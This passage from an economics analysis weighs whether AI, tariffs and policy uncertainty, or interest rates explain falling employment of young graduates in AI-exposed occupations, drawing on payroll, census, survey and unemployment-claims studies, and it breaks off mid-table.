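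Hiring can have such a large effect because about a quarter of the people in a four-year age group age out of it each year. If employers stop replacing them, the group shrinks quickly even without layoffs. A firm that needs fewer beginners can also leave vacancies unfilled more easily than it can dismiss people. One would therefore expect AI to reduce hiring, but other causes could do the same.

### Not only a technology slump

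Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. A tax change in 2022 also stopped firms from immediately deducting the cost of developing software. Either could have reduced hiring of young programmers even without AI.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison without computer occupations, and then without technology firms. In the sample that starts in 2021, young workers' employment growth was 19.3 percentage points lower in the most exposed quintile than in the least exposed. The difference was 19.0 points without computer occupations and 16.6 without technology firms, so technology firms account for at most a small part of it.

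The researchers also tried five other measures of AI exposure, and with each one, young workers' employment in the most exposed quintile fell by 10 to 13%. Controlling for interest-rate exposure and remote work changed the main estimate only a little, but controlling for education cut it roughly in half.

The decline in young workers' employment also varied by state and region. The researchers grouped states by how much their residents use Claude relative to the size of the labour force. In the states with the most use, young workers' employment in the most exposed quintile fell by about 19%, and the decline was smallest in the states with the least use. By region, young workers' employment in that quintile fell by 21% in the West, 13% in the Northeast, 9% in the Midwest and 7% in the South. This pattern fits the AI explanation, but states that use a lot of AI differ from the others in many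 ways, including how many people work in technology or from home.

### Automation use and complementary use

If AI reduces hiring by replacing beginners, the losses should appear in occupations where people hand whole tasks to it, not where they use it to improve their own work. In the first Claude data the researchers used, from March 2025, accountants and receptionists ranked high on automation, while chief executives and registered nurses ranked high on complementary use.

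Occupations that use Claude a lot tend to have more automation use and more complementary use, so the researchers put both, along with overall use, into a single regression. They report each result per standard deviation, a measure of how widely occupations differ. For 22 to 25-year-olds, one standard deviation more automation use was associated with about 10 percentage points less employment growth, as the table shows. The relationship weakens with each older age group. More complementary use was associated with no significant change in growth for young workers and slightly faster growth for workers over 40.

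With Claude data from September 2025 to April 2026, which also include use through other companies' software, the automation figure for the youngest group is 8.4 points, so the finding doesn't depend on how people used Claude in one month. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call it their most direct evidence on the mechanism, and it would be hard to explain by other causes. For example, there is no obvious reason why higher interest rates would hurt young workers more in occupations whose tasks people more often delegate to a chatbot, such as accounting, than in others, such as nursing.

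Still, the evidence is less clear for complementary use than for automation use. Occupations with low complementary scores have hardly any Claude use of either kind, so the ranking partly separates jobs where people use AI from jobs where they don't. The results were similar when the researchers dropped occupations with little use. But young workers' employment did not clearly rise or fall with complementary use in the first Claude data, and the pattern in the newer data is mixed. The Claude data also begin more than two years after the study's employment data, so they can't show that employers automated the work before they stopped hiring.

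### Why pay hardly moved

When employers want fewer workers of a certain kind, those workers' pay usually falls or grows more slowly. In the ADP records, however, average base pay, adjusted for inflation, changed similarly in jobs more and less exposed to AI. This average could mislead, because a firm that stops hiring beginners is left with longer-serving, better-paid staff, which raises average pay even if nobody gets a raise. The researchers therefore looked at new hires separately and found no clear relationship between AI exposure and young people's starting pay. Among people who stayed at the same firm, pay grew a little more slowly in exposed jobs, but this was true at all ages.

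One possible explanation is that firms are reluctant to lower the salaries they offer, so they adjust the number of hires instead. Another is that AI pushes pay in both directions. Workers may earn more if AI takes over the easy parts of a job and leaves them the harder work, but less if it takes over the expert parts. The records also leave out bonuses, commissions and company shares, which matter most in well-paid office jobs. The pay data therefore do little to support or weaken the case, though they make it less likely that young people just lost interest in these jobs, since employers short of applicants would normally have to offer more.

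### What the researchers themselves conclude

Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their findings as descriptive facts, not estimates of what AI caused. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the revised study, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen write that they can't yet say definitively whether AI is responsible. They think AI may be playing a meaningful role, mainly because the gap kept widening after interest rates peaked and because of the age and automation patterns. But they also note that some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, that it shrinks when they account for education, and that it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys.

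The Stanford Digital Economy Lab also acknowledges on its dashboard that, with the broadest set of controls, the declines in occupations exposed to AI become statistically significant only in 2024. The lab thinks other factors probably caused the earlier declines. This position is much more modest than the claim that ChatGPT's release set off the decline, and more plausible, since employers needed time to adopt the technology.

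### Government data on hiring

The ADP findings come from one company's records, so they would be stronger if other data showed the same pattern. *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper by Tucker, uses government data that match workers to their employers. These data don't record occupations, so Tucker measured exposure to AI for each combination of industry and state, such as insurance in Ohio, and followed hires of 22- to 24-year-olds.

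In the most exposed fifth of these combinations, young workers' employment fell by 12%, after statistical adjustment, over the ten quarters following ChatGPT's release. It remained stable in less exposed industries. The 12% fall is close to the 15% gap in the ADP records at about the same time, although the two calculations differ. Most of the fall came from reduced hiring. A few sectors dominate the most exposed group, but Tucker found the same link between exposure and weaker hiring within most sectors. Hiring to replace people who had left also dropped abruptly for young workers, compared with older workers in the same industries.

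The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but this is mostly not good news for graduates, because the rate can recover while employers still hire fewer people than before. The rate is the number of hires divided by the number of people employed. Suppose an industry has 100 young workers, a quarter of whom leave each year, and employers hire 25 to replace them. If employers cut hiring to 20 a year, the rate drops to 20%. More people then leave than arrive, so the workforce shrinks until it reaches 80. At that size, 20 workers leave each year and the 20 hires are again 25% of the workforce, even though employers are hiring a fifth fewer people than they used to.

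In this example the workforce also stops shrinking. If the same is true of the exposed industries, their employment of young workers may have settled at a permanently lower level instead of continuing to fall. That would be hard to reconcile with the ADP gap, which was still widening in mid-2026, but Tucker's results end about a year earlier.

The timing is a larger problem, because Tucker found that hiring fell immediately after ChatGPT's release, when very few employers could have reorganized their work around it. Some may have hired less in anticipation, but the sharpest drop in Tucker's data came in a period for which the Stanford lab mostly blames other factors. Tucker also attributes up to a quarter of the relative employment decline to interest-rate shocks and finds that some shifts date from the pandemic. The study is good evidence of a real and widespread decline, but it does less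 to show that AI started it.

### New entrants in the household survey

In *Young workers' employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, Atkinson and Yamco of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas looked for the same pattern in the Current Population Survey. Because the survey reaches few people in any one group, they divided occupations into only three exposure groups and averaged the results over twelve months.

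Among workers aged 20 to 24, the share employed in the most exposed occupations fell from 16.4% in November 2022 to 15.5% in September 2025, a proportional fall of about 5%. This is well below the ADP figures, although the age range and exposure groups differ. Employment held steady or rose for other groups of workers. People aged 20 to 24 make up only about 9% of the labour force, so the decline would add at most 0.1 percentage points to the national unemployment rate (0.9 × 0.09 ≈ 0.08), even if everyone affected were out of work.

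The survey follows the same people for several months, so Atkinson and Yamco could see where the decline came from. Young people in exposed jobs had not become more likely to lose them, and unemployed people in all groups were finding jobs more slowly. The difference between more and less exposed occupations appeared among people entering the labour force, a group that includes new graduates. The share of young entrants who found work in a highly exposed occupation within their first month fell by more than three percentage points after November 2023, while the share who found work in the least exposed occupations held steady. Atkinson and Yamco found no comparable pattern in earlier business cycles.

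They also explain that unemployment figures can miss an effect on graduates because the survey records an unemployed person's occupation as their most recent job. An unemployed computer science graduate who has only worked in a café counts as a café worker. A study that finds no rise in unemployment among programmers therefore provides little evidence about people who wanted to become programmers.

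Atkinson and Yamco call the effect small and subtle, and warn that something else linked to AI exposure, such as education, could have caused it. In a later article from the same bank, *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates*, Smith (2026) goes further and concludes that AI has reduced demand for jobs whose tasks it can do more efficiently than people.

### Unemployment claims in California

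Layoffs are easier to trace than vacancies that employers never fill, because people who lose their jobs can claim unemployment insurance. *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) matched claims to AI exposure scores using the occupation each claimant chose from a list. It found no sign of a statewide surge in AI-related layoffs up to May 2026. Workers in highly exposed occupations filed 30.3% of claims in 2023 to 2025, up from 27.8% in 2017 to 2019, but the increase was not statistically significant.

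Graduates were an exception. Monthly claims from people with a bachelor's degree in highly exposed jobs rose from about 13,000 in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023. By May 2026 they had fallen to about 16,000, still nearly a quarter above the November 2022 level. Claims also rose and stayed high among exposed workers in the San Francisco Bay Area.

To check that their method could detect AI layoffs, Hyman and colleagues picked six large employers that had publicly attributed mass layoffs to AI. Unemployment claims from those firms jumped in the week of the layoffs, and workers highly exposed to AI filed a disproportionate share of them. This shows that the data capture large layoffs. However, the firms were chosen partly on the basis of their own explanations, and blaming AI may look better than admitting to weak sales.

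These results give mixed support to the case that AI is the cause. The peak in mid-2023 came when technology companies were laying off staff they had hired during the pandemic, and Hyman and colleagues think such post-pandemic adjustment probably explains the initial rise. They find the high level of claims in 2025 and 2026 harder to explain without AI, but don't rule out other causes. They also found no disproportionate increase among young claimants. That isn't strong evidence against an effect on beginners, because many young people haven't worked long enough to qualify, and graduates who never find a first job can't be laid off. The claims add some evidence of layoffs among established graduates, for whom the ADP records show little change.

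### Where the graduates went

Payroll records show that fewer young people work in AI-exposed occupations, but not what happened to those who would have taken those jobs. *Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) instead follows graduates by college major. It scores each major by averaging the AI exposure scores of the occupations its recent graduates entered before ChatGPT. If 60% of a major's graduates went into jobs with a score of 0.6 and 40% into jobs with a score of 0.2, the major would score 0.44.

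Basing the score on earlier graduates matters because, if banks have stopped hiring economics graduates and they now work in shops, a score based on their current jobs would make economics look safe from AI. Orr and colleagues then used a Census Bureau dataset to compare graduates' employment and earnings at fixed times after graduation.

For graduates of the most exposed majors, initial employment fell by five percentage points and earnings by 13%, according to the Census Bureau's summary of *Graduating into Disruption*. Part of the fall in earnings came from a shift into lower-paying sectors, including retail and food service, as Gioino (2026) reported in *College grads shut out of AI-exposed majors since 2022 are ending up*. Of the evidence for the AI case, this comes closest to measuring what happened to new graduates, although a slump in technology hiring would hurt many of the same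 majors. The fall in earnings is compatible with the flat pay in the ADP records, because an accounting graduate who takes a job in a shop earns less even if starting pay for accountants hasn't changed.

A graduate who becomes a shop assistant instead of an accountant is counted twice in the 19% gap, once as a loss in exposed occupations and once as a gain in less exposed ones. In the extreme case where AI caused the entire gap and everyone it displaced found a less exposed job within the ADP sample, total employment of 22 to 25-year-olds would be the same with or without AI, about 2% below its 2022 level. Without AI, the exposed occupations would then have had about 98 young workers for every 100 in 2022, instead of 89, a loss of about 9%. The fall in employment among graduates of exposed majors suggests that some did not find other work, which would put the loss between 9 and 19% if AI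 were the only cause.

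## The case that tariffs and policy uncertainty are the cause

In July 2025, before Brynjolfsson and colleagues first published their payroll study, the Berkeley economist Brad DeLong blamed new graduates' struggles on uncertainty about government policy and argued that AI was almost certainly not the main reason. *One economist on AI and jobs* (Zaccone, 2025) reproduces the opening of DeLong's essay, whose title begins "Policy Uncertainty, Not 'AI'-Automation". The economist Paul Krugman had made a similar argument shortly before in *Bad Times for College Graduates*.

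Krugman thought AI was too new to explain such a large change. He suggested that employers were holding off on hiring because they couldn't predict government policy. A firm deciding where to invest needs to know what its imports will cost in a year or two, and in mid-2025 nobody knew whether tariffs would return to their old level or stay at their highest in 90 years. Immigration policy was just as unpredictable. Within a few days, the Trump administration promised to spare farms and hotels from disruptive raids and then reversed itself. Krugman argued that firms facing this uncertainty avoid commitments they may soon regret, so they keep their current staff but don't take on graduates, who need time and money before they become effective.

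DeLong added that a hiring freeze reinforces itself, because workers who worry about the job market stop changing employers and fewer positions open up (Lichtenberg 2025, *Top economist Brad DeLong to recent college grads*). At a conference that October, he compared hiring for the best-paid office jobs to buying an expensive machine that lasts for years, and called such hiring "a 15-year commitment" (*The State of the National Labor Market for Recent College Graduates*).

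The argument requires only that the employer spends money on training and can't get it back if the job disappears. It doesn't depend on the fifteen years, which is a long time for a first job, especially as most American employers can dismiss staff whenever they like.

### Why an uncertain firm waits

Economists call the benefit of postponing such a decision the option value of waiting. Suppose that in her first year a beginner costs a firm $30,000 more than she earns for it. If tariffs stay low, the firm makes a profit of $80,000 from her work in later years. If they rise, it has no work for her, lets her go and makes nothing. Both outcomes are equally likely, so hiring her now brings an expected profit of $10,000:

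−30,000 + 0.5 × 80,000 + 0.5 × 0 = 10,000

The firm could instead wait a year until it knows what tariffs will be, and hire only if they stay low. Suppose the delay would then cost it $10,000 in lost profit. The expected profit from waiting is still twice as high:

0.5 × (80,000 − 30,000 − 10,000) + 0.5 × 0 = 20,000

The firm therefore waits, even though hiring now would be profitable on average. The table compares this hire with three others that would also have an expected profit of $10,000 if made now. The delay costs $10,000 in every case. All figures in the table are in thousands of dollars.

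| Possible hire | First-year cost | Later profit if tariffs stay low | Later profit if tariffs rise | Expected profit from hiring now | Expected profit from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 30 | 80 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Beginner, with no uncertainty | 30 | 40 | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| Experienced worker | 5 | 30 | 0 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Beginner at a firm that tariffs hardly affect | 30 | 45 | 35 | 10 | 2.5 |

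The firm does better by waiting only in the first row. Without uncertainty, it would hire the beginner at once, even though her average value is the same. It would hire the experienced worker at once even with uncertainty, because it has less to lose if tariffs rise. Policy uncertainty could therefore hurt graduates while barely affecting older workers, which is the same age pattern that supports the AI explanation.

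As the last row shows, uncertainty delays a hire only if the hire would be a mistake if the bad outcome happened. The argument may apply to a carmaker, but it probably doesn't apply to an accountancy firm whose clients can absorb the tariffs.

If this argument is right, firms that delayed hiring because of uncertainty should resume it once policy settles, though some may then hire from the class of 2026 instead of the class of 2025.

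### Dearer inputs, weaker demand and uncertainty

Tariffs can reduce hiring even when everyone knows what they will be. A furniture maker that buys tariffed steel has to raise its prices, accept lower profits or cut other costs, such as hiring, unless its foreign suppliers lower their prices to offset the tariff. Mostly they didn't. *New Section 301 tariffs target China, EU and 12 other trade partners* (Almazora, 2026) cites a New York Fed estimate that American firms and households bore about 90% of the cost of the 2025 tariffs. But tariffs also protect firms that compete with imports, and those firms may hire more.

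Higher prices also leave households with less to spend, which reduces demand even for services that use no imports. York and Durante of the Tax Foundation, a think tank, estimate that the tariffs cost the average household $1,000 in 2025. The Budget Lab at Yale forecast that tariffs would cut economic growth by half a percentage point in both 2025 and 2026 and raise unemployment by 0.3 points, according to CGTN's *U.S. consumers hit with highest tariffs since 1934, Yale study finds* (2025).

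Recent graduates' unemployment rate rose by 0.9 percentage points between January and the last quarter of 2025. The weaker demand forecast by the Yale lab could explain the whole rise only if it affected recent graduates three times as much as the average worker. The forecast may also have been too high. The Yale lab put the average tariff at 18.3% by the end of July 2025. But according to the Tax Foundation, importers paid tariffs equal to only 7.7% of the value of imported goods over the whole year, up from 2.4% in 2024. The yearly average includes the months before most of the tariffs began, which explains part of the difference.

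Policy uncertainty can stop a firm from hiring before its costs or sales change. The Trump administration changed the tariff system more than 50 times between January 2025 and November 2026, according to a count by York reported in *Trump Readies New Tariff Hikes for Dozens of Countries* (Rainey, 2026).

### Two studies of the 2025 tariffs

US employers added an average of 170,000 jobs a month in 2024 but 75,000 a month from January to August 2025. In *Higher Tariffs Might Have Created Headwinds to Employment Growth in 2025*, Matschke and Dzholos of the Kansas City Fed estimated how much of this slowdown came directly from tariffs. They compared 25 sectors whose reliance on imports ranged from an import share of 3.0% in financial services to 22.2% in motor vehicles and parts.

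For each sector, Matschke and Dzholos subtracted average job growth in 2022 and 2023 from job growth in 2025. They then fitted a line relating this change to the sector's reliance on imports. Sectors that relied more on imports had slowed more. Matschke and Dzholos used the line to estimate how much a sector with no imports would have slowed, and attributed any slowdown beyond that to tariffs.

By this calculation, the economy would have added 19,000 more jobs a month without the direct effect of tariffs. That is a fifth of the fall in monthly job growth from 170,000 to 75,000, and the missing jobs were enough to raise the national unemployment rate by about 0.1 percentage points. Matschke and Dzholos say they can't rule out that the direct effect was zero, but the relationship became stronger and statistically significant when they gave larger sectors more weight.

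Sectors that import a lot, such as machinery, motor vehicles and construction, also depend heavily on credit, so high interest rates could have slowed them more than other sectors. That slowdown would appear in the line as an effect of tariffs.

The Chicago Fed's *The Short-Run Employment Effects of the 2025 U.S. Tariffs* (2026) separates the harm tariffs do by making inputs more expensive from the benefit of protection. It measures tariff costs by multiplying the tariff rate by the imported share of an industry's inputs. If an industry imports 20% of its inputs and pays a 25% tariff on them, its costs rise by 5%. It measures protection by multiplying the tariff rate by the share of American consumption that imports supply. If 40% of the chairs Americans buy are imported and the tariff on chairs is 25%, chair makers get a protection score of 10%.

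The researchers then estimated this regression:

$$\Delta g_i = a + b\,C_i + c\,P_i + d\,F_i + u_i$$

$\Delta g_i$ is industry $i$'s average monthly job growth from April to December 2025 minus its average from November 2024 to March 2025. $C_i$ is the increase in tariff costs and $P_i$ the increase in protection. $F_i$ is the share of foreign-born workers, included to account for the simultaneous immigration crackdown, and $u_i$ is the unexplained remainder. The table gives the two relevant estimates, with standard errors, which measure their uncertainty, in parentheses.

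| | All 57 industries | 18 manufacturing industries |
|---|---|---|
| Tariff costs ($b$) | −0.010 (0.073) | −0.150 (0.198) |
| Protection ($c$) | 0.032 (0.032) | 0.139 (0.113) |

None of the four estimates differs significantly from zero. In manufacturing, they have the expected signs, with higher costs reducing job growth and protection increasing it by nearly as much. The industries that paid the most for inputs also tended to get the most protection, so the two effects may have cancelled out. But with only 18 industries, the manufacturing estimate for costs is compatible with a loss three times as large or with a gain.

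The comparison could also miss an effect if employers changed their hiring in anticipation of tariffs, because the base period begins with the November 2024 election and ends after the first tariffs took effect.

### What comparisons between industries leave out

Like any difference-in-differences analysis, both studies leave out effects that are the same in every industry. If uncertainty reduced job growth by the same amount in car factories and hospitals, the line in the Kansas City study would shift down without becoming steeper. In the Chicago regression, the loss would be included in the constant, $a$. The constant was negative and statistically significant across all industries, but a general slowdown from any cause would lower it.

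The Kansas City Fed acknowledges that it did not try to measure the effect of general pessimism about the economy, and the Chicago Fed notes that its method is unlikely to detect a fall in overall demand. The investment firm Apollo made a simpler comparison in *Job Growth Negative in Tariff-Impacted Sectors*, which found that employment was shrinking in sectors that tariffs hit directly, but that job growth had also slowed in the others.

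The comparisons are more informative about higher input costs, and they suggest that these costs explain little of the fall in graduate hiring. According to EPI, the two sectors that employ the most young graduates are private education and health services, and professional and business services. The Kansas City Fed puts their import shares at 5.5% and 4.9%, compared with 22.2% for motor vehicles. Its method makes the effect proportional to the import share, so the slowdown in professional and business services would be less than a quarter of that in motor vehicles (4.9 / 22.2 ≈ 0.22).

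Tariffs could therefore explain most of the fall in graduate hiring only if they worked mainly through demand or uncertainty, the two channels that these studies can't measure. The studies also count all jobs, not new hires, so an industry that hired fewer graduates but also lost fewer experienced workers could show no change.

### Whether hiring was already falling before April 2025

The broad tariffs were announced on 2 April 2025, after much of the bad news about graduates. Graduate unemployment peaked at 5.8% in the first quarter, a figure The Atlantic's *Something Alarming Is Happening to the Job Market* reported in April. It fell to 4.9% in the second quarter, when the tariff news was most alarming. Handshake's 15% fall in listings, measured up to mid-April, also came almost entirely before the announcement.

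Planned growth in hiring fell from 7.3% to 0.6% before the tariff announcement of 2 April 2025. Employers answered the second survey between 18 February and 21 March, according to NACE's *Employers Expect Hiring to Level Off for the College Class of 2025*. They could have been reacting to the first tariffs on China, Canada and Mexico, or to threats of more.

The size of the cut wasn't unusual either. According to NACE's *Job Outlook 2025 Spring Update* (2025), employers also lowered their hiring plans between autumn and spring for the class of 2023, from a 14.7% increase to a 3.9% increase, and for the class of 2024, from a 1.9% decrease to a 5.8% decrease. The 6.7-point cut for the class of 2025 lies between those cuts of 10.8 and 3.9 points, which came without new tariffs on this scale.

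Some of the survey's results fit the tariff explanation. The share of employers planning to hire the same number of graduates as the year before rose from 57.1% to 64.6%, while the shares planning to hire more and fewer both fell. We would expect this if many employers had decided to wait.

The largest planned cuts were also in industries that rely on imports. Motor vehicle manufacturers planned to hire 30.7% fewer graduates than in 2024, and computer and electronics manufacturers planned to hire 26.2% fewer. Together they planned 1,120 fewer hires. Across the 16 industries for which NACE gives figures, planned hiring rose by 0.5%, but without these two industries it would have risen by 4.0%. However, the figures for the two industries come from 15 firms, and wholesalers, which also depend on trade, planned to hire 30.3% more graduates.

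Graduates' unemployment rate rose again later in 2025, from 4.9% in the second quarter to 5.7% in the fourth, as one would expect if employers had postponed hiring the class that graduated in May and June. Tariffs could therefore have contributed to this second rise, but they don't explain the first well unless employers reacted months in advance. The St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) found that young adults' employment has been falling behind that of older workers since April 2023, which tariffs can't explain. One of Krugman's readers made a similar objection at the time, citing newspaper articles from May 2024 about how miserable the search for a first job had become.

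### What the uncertainty index adds

Economists often measure policy uncertainty with an index developed by Baker, Bloom and Davis, which counts newspaper articles that mention the economy, policy and uncertainty together. A similar index covers trade policy alone. Newspaper coverage doesn't necessarily reflect how uncertain employers feel.

Torsten Slok, Apollo's chief economist, observed in *Strong Economy, but Weak Labor Market Because of Lower Immigration?*, a note probably from September 2025, that uncertainty about trade and economic policy was returning to more normal levels. Restaurant bookings, air travel and retail sales were solid, yet the labour market was softening. He suggested that lower immigration might be the reason. Lower immigration could explain why employers added fewer jobs, because fewer people were available to fill them, but a smaller supply of workers should normally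 make it easier for graduates to find work.

Graduate unemployment kept rising until the end of the year, which is a difficulty for the tariff explanation if uncertainty was already falling in September. But employers set their recruitment plans months ahead, so hiring may have responded late. Uncertainty can also stay well above normal after falling from a very high peak. AllMind's *Young People Are Falling Behind, but Not Because of AI*, an automated summary of a 2026 article, describes the uncertainty index as still at historically high levels.

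Even a perfect match between the policy uncertainty index and graduate hiring would be weak evidence that uncertainty caused the fall. The index is a single national measure, so economists can't use it to compare places with more and less uncertainty. AI use was also rising in 2025 and could have caused the same fall.

### Tariffs and graduate hiring in 2026

On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind most of the 2025 tariffs did not authorize them. The ruling covered tariffs of up to 25% on Canada and Mexico, up to 145% on some Chinese goods and at least 10% on all other countries, according to the American Society of International Law. If tariffs had been holding back the hiring of graduates, hiring should have recovered once they were gone.

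The tariffs were gone only for days before the administration introduced a temporary 10% tariff on 24 February under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which permits such tariffs for 150 days. The Court of International Trade ruled against that tariff too in May, Almazora reports. In July, with the temporary tariff about to expire, Trump imposed double-digit tariffs on dozens of countries, according to WTOP News' *Trump imposes double-digit tariffs on dozens of countries* (2026). These rest on Section 301 of the same act, which covers unfair trade practices, in this case forced labour.

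The legal basis for the tariffs changed, but the average tariff rose only from 11.0% to 11.2% between 21 and 24 July, according to Fritz (2026), *The US tariff level barely moves as Section 122 lapses*. These figures apply the official rates to the value of trade, so they are higher than what importers actually pay as a share of the value of their imports. Importers paid 2.3% in January 2025 and 7.1% in March 2026, according to Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Effective Tariff Rates and Revenues* (2026).

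Tariffs are likely to change again. In November 2026, the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR, 2026) determined that 14 economies were burdening US commerce through excess manufacturing capacity. The resulting tariffs could start in January 2027, and York expects them to raise the average official rate from 12% to more than 14%, roughly where it was before the Supreme Court ruling.

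The table sets these events beside the New York Fed's unemployment rate for recent graduates.

| Period | Tariff policy | Recent graduates unemployed |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Before the new tariffs | 4.8% |
| March 2025 | First tariffs on China, Canada and Mexico | 5.8% |
| June 2025 | Broad tariffs announced in April, then partly paused | 4.9% |
| Fourth quarter 2025 | High tariffs in force, truce with China | 5.7% |
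| First quarter 2026 | Supreme Court ruling, temporary 10% tariff | 5.7% |
| Third quarter 2026 | Section 301 tariffs replace the temporary one | 5.2% |

Graduate unemployment fell in 2026, but the timing does not suggest that tariffs were the reason. It was lowest in the third quarter, when the average official tariff was again above 11% and the administration was in a new trade dispute with Canada.

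Hiring plans improved earlier. NACE surveyed employers between 12 February and 17 March 2026, so most of the survey period fell after the ruling. The median employer planned to hire 5.6% more graduates than the year before, compared with a planned cut of 2.4% in autumn 2025. This timing fits the tariff explanation, but the employers' reasons and the industries planning cuts do not. Employers who planned to hire more mostly cited company growth and succession planning. According to NACE, four of the five industries with the largest planned cuts were in manufacturing, including electronics and chemicals, although manufacturers should have gained most from lower tariffs.

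The ruling is a poor test of the uncertainty argument, since it removed one set of tariffs without making the next set easier to predict. The national hiring rate also fell from 3.5% in March 2026 to 3.2% as employers dealt with a new source of uncertainty, the war with Iran, according to The Daily Upside's *Don't Blame AI for Youth Unemployment*. The evidence from 2026 therefore counts against a large effect of tariff levels on graduates, but it is of little use in judging whether a long period of predictable policy would revive hiring.

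### Waiting to see what AI will do

In the example of the beginner who costs $30,000 to train, the firm could be unsure about AI instead of tariffs. It earns $80,000 if AI can't do her work two years from now, and has wasted the training if AI can. The calculation is the same as it was for tariffs, so the firm again decides to wait.

DeLong himself moved towards this view. In October 2025, he accepted Brynjolfsson's finding that hiring had fallen sharply in the jobs most exposed to AI. The business people he talked to expected AI to make workers so productive within three or four years that firms would need fewer of them, and they were already choosing staff with that in mind. He denied that AI was having this effect yet. He thought tariffs added to the uncertainty. In April 2026, Axios also named uncertainty as the leading explanation for graduates' troubles, and described chief executives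 who had paused junior hiring because of a combination of tariffs, geopolitics and AI.

*Smells Like Teen Unemployment*, from the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, distinguishes employers who are holding off on hiring because they are uncertain about AI from employers who use AI to do young workers' tasks. Firms that are only waiting may resume hiring when they learn that AI still requires people to work with it, but where AI already does the work, the vacancies probably won't return.

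The effects of employers anticipating AI are hard to distinguish in the data from the effects of AI actually replacing work. Anticipation would reduce hiring in the occupations that employers expect AI to transform, and beginners would suffer most because they need the most training. Payroll records show the same pattern. Anticipation could even explain the surprisingly early drop in hiring that Tucker found. So when a study finds fewer young workers in AI-exposed jobs, AI may be the cause even if it hasn't replaced a single task.

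DeLong himself raised an objection to the idea. A firm that expects to need fewer people in five years might do better to lay off its expensive senior engineers and hire cheap young ones who know the newest tools. He suspects that technology firms avoid this because they want employees to believe the company will be loyal to them. Leaving a vacancy unfilled damages that belief less than layoffs do.

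Spending on AI may also leave companies less money to hire graduates. In his July essay, DeLong argued that technology firms see AI chips as essential to their future and junior staff as a cost they can postpone. A company that buys more chips and hires fewer graduates for this reason is reacting to AI, even if none of its software can do a graduate's job.

### Industries hit by several shocks at once

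Slok argues that economists may mistake the effects of other shocks for those of AI. In a February 2026 presentation, Apollo (2026) listed 28 groups of AI-sensitive industries, some overlapping, and marked which were also sensitive to interest rates, immigration or trade. The groups include credit, insurance, legal services, couriers and warehousing. Slok concluded that some combination of these shocks, not AI alone, had probably slowed employment in AI-exposed industries (Rogelberg, 2026, *Gen Z graduates are blaming AI for their unemployment woes*).

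In June, Slok (2026) went further in *Mistaking a Hiring Freeze for a Robot*, calling the general low-hire, low-fire market a far more likely cause of graduates' difficulties than AI, which companies had barely begun to use when those difficulties began. According to Rogelberg, Slok dates their start to around April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release and almost three years before the first of the 2025 tariffs.

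The overlap between industries is a good reason to distrust comparisons of whole industries, but a list of sensitive industries doesn't show how much each shock contributed. A warehouse and a law firm can both be sensitive to trade, but to different degrees. The argument is also weaker against the payroll study, which compared jobs inside the same firm in the same month and still found a decline among young workers in exposed occupations. Trade or interest rates could explain that only if they hurt a firm's junior analysts more than its junior sales staff. Uncertainty could have that effect if analysts take longer to train, but nobody has shown that they do.

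## The case that interest rates and a general hiring slowdown are the cause

The Federal Reserve started raising interest rates in March 2022, a month before Slok dates the start of graduates' difficulties. In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) argue that these rises, the sharpest in four decades, are the most plausible explanation for the pattern that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in payroll records. Both work for Google, Curto Millet as its chief economist. Google sells AI products, so it benefits if people don't blame AI for lost jobs, but several other economists have checked the argument.

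Iscenko and Curto Millet argue that the timing makes AI an unlikely cause of the early decline in young people's employment. Among software engineers and customer service workers, almost half of the decline had happened by June 2023, about seven months after ChatGPT's release. Employers could hardly have reorganized junior work so quickly. OpenAI first let businesses build ChatGPT's model into their own software in March 2023, and it launched a version with privacy guarantees for companies only that August. In the last quarter of 2023, fewer than 10% of large businesses planned to use AI in producing goods or services within six months. Job postings for the occupations most exposed to AI had also peaked in spring 2022, before ChatGPT's release.

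This is a strong argument against AI as the main cause of the early decline. It is less relevant to later years. Iscenko and Curto Millet were also responding to the first version of the payroll study, which ended in July 2025.

### From interest rates to graduate hiring

Higher interest rates make borrowing more expensive and reduce customers' spending. They also lower the present value of future profits, which matters most for hiring beginners, because they cost a firm money while they train and the firm earns it back in later years.

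Suppose that training a beginner costs a firm $30,000 now and brings in an extra $35,000 three years later. If the firm can borrow at 2%, the later profit is worth about $33,000 today, so hiring her pays. At 7% it is worth less than $29,000, and the firm would lose money:

35,000 / 1.02³ ≈ 33,000

35,000 / 1.07³ ≈ 28,600

An experienced worker who covers her costs in the first year would still be worth hiring.

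This explains why rate rises would hurt beginners, but not why beginners in AI-exposed jobs did worst. Iscenko and Curto Millet argue that those jobs are concentrated in the sectors most sensitive to the cost of capital, which are information, finance and insurance, and professional and technical services. These sectors employ about 38% of workers in the most exposed quintile, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed. If this argument is right, the AI exposure score partly measures exposure to interest rates.

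They add that postings for AI-exposed occupations also fell more than others in early 2020, when generative AI can't have been the reason. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that actual hiring fell less in exposed jobs during the pandemic, so these jobs probably don't always suffer most in a slump.

The sector argument also does not cover the other 62% of workers in the most exposed quintile. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that in professional, information and financial services, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations fell behind that in the least exposed between 2022 and 2024. The gap was 23 percentage points in the ADP records and 21 points in the American Community Survey, a large government household survey. In education, health and public administration, the gap was only 7 points in the ADP records, and in the survey young people's employment did better in the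 most exposed occupations than in the least exposed.

These figures partly support Iscenko and Curto Millet, because the gap is largest in the sectors they identify. But the gap is between different jobs within those sectors, so interest rates can explain it only if they hurt the AI-exposed jobs more than the others.

### Why a hiring freeze shrinks the youngest group

Young workers usually suffer most in downturns, partly because fewer people change jobs and leave vacancies. Iscenko and Curto Millet argue that arithmetic adds to the effect. They imagine an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, where employers hire nobody and lay nobody off for a year. The table shows the result with 100 workers at each age.

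| Age | Before the freeze | One year later | Change |
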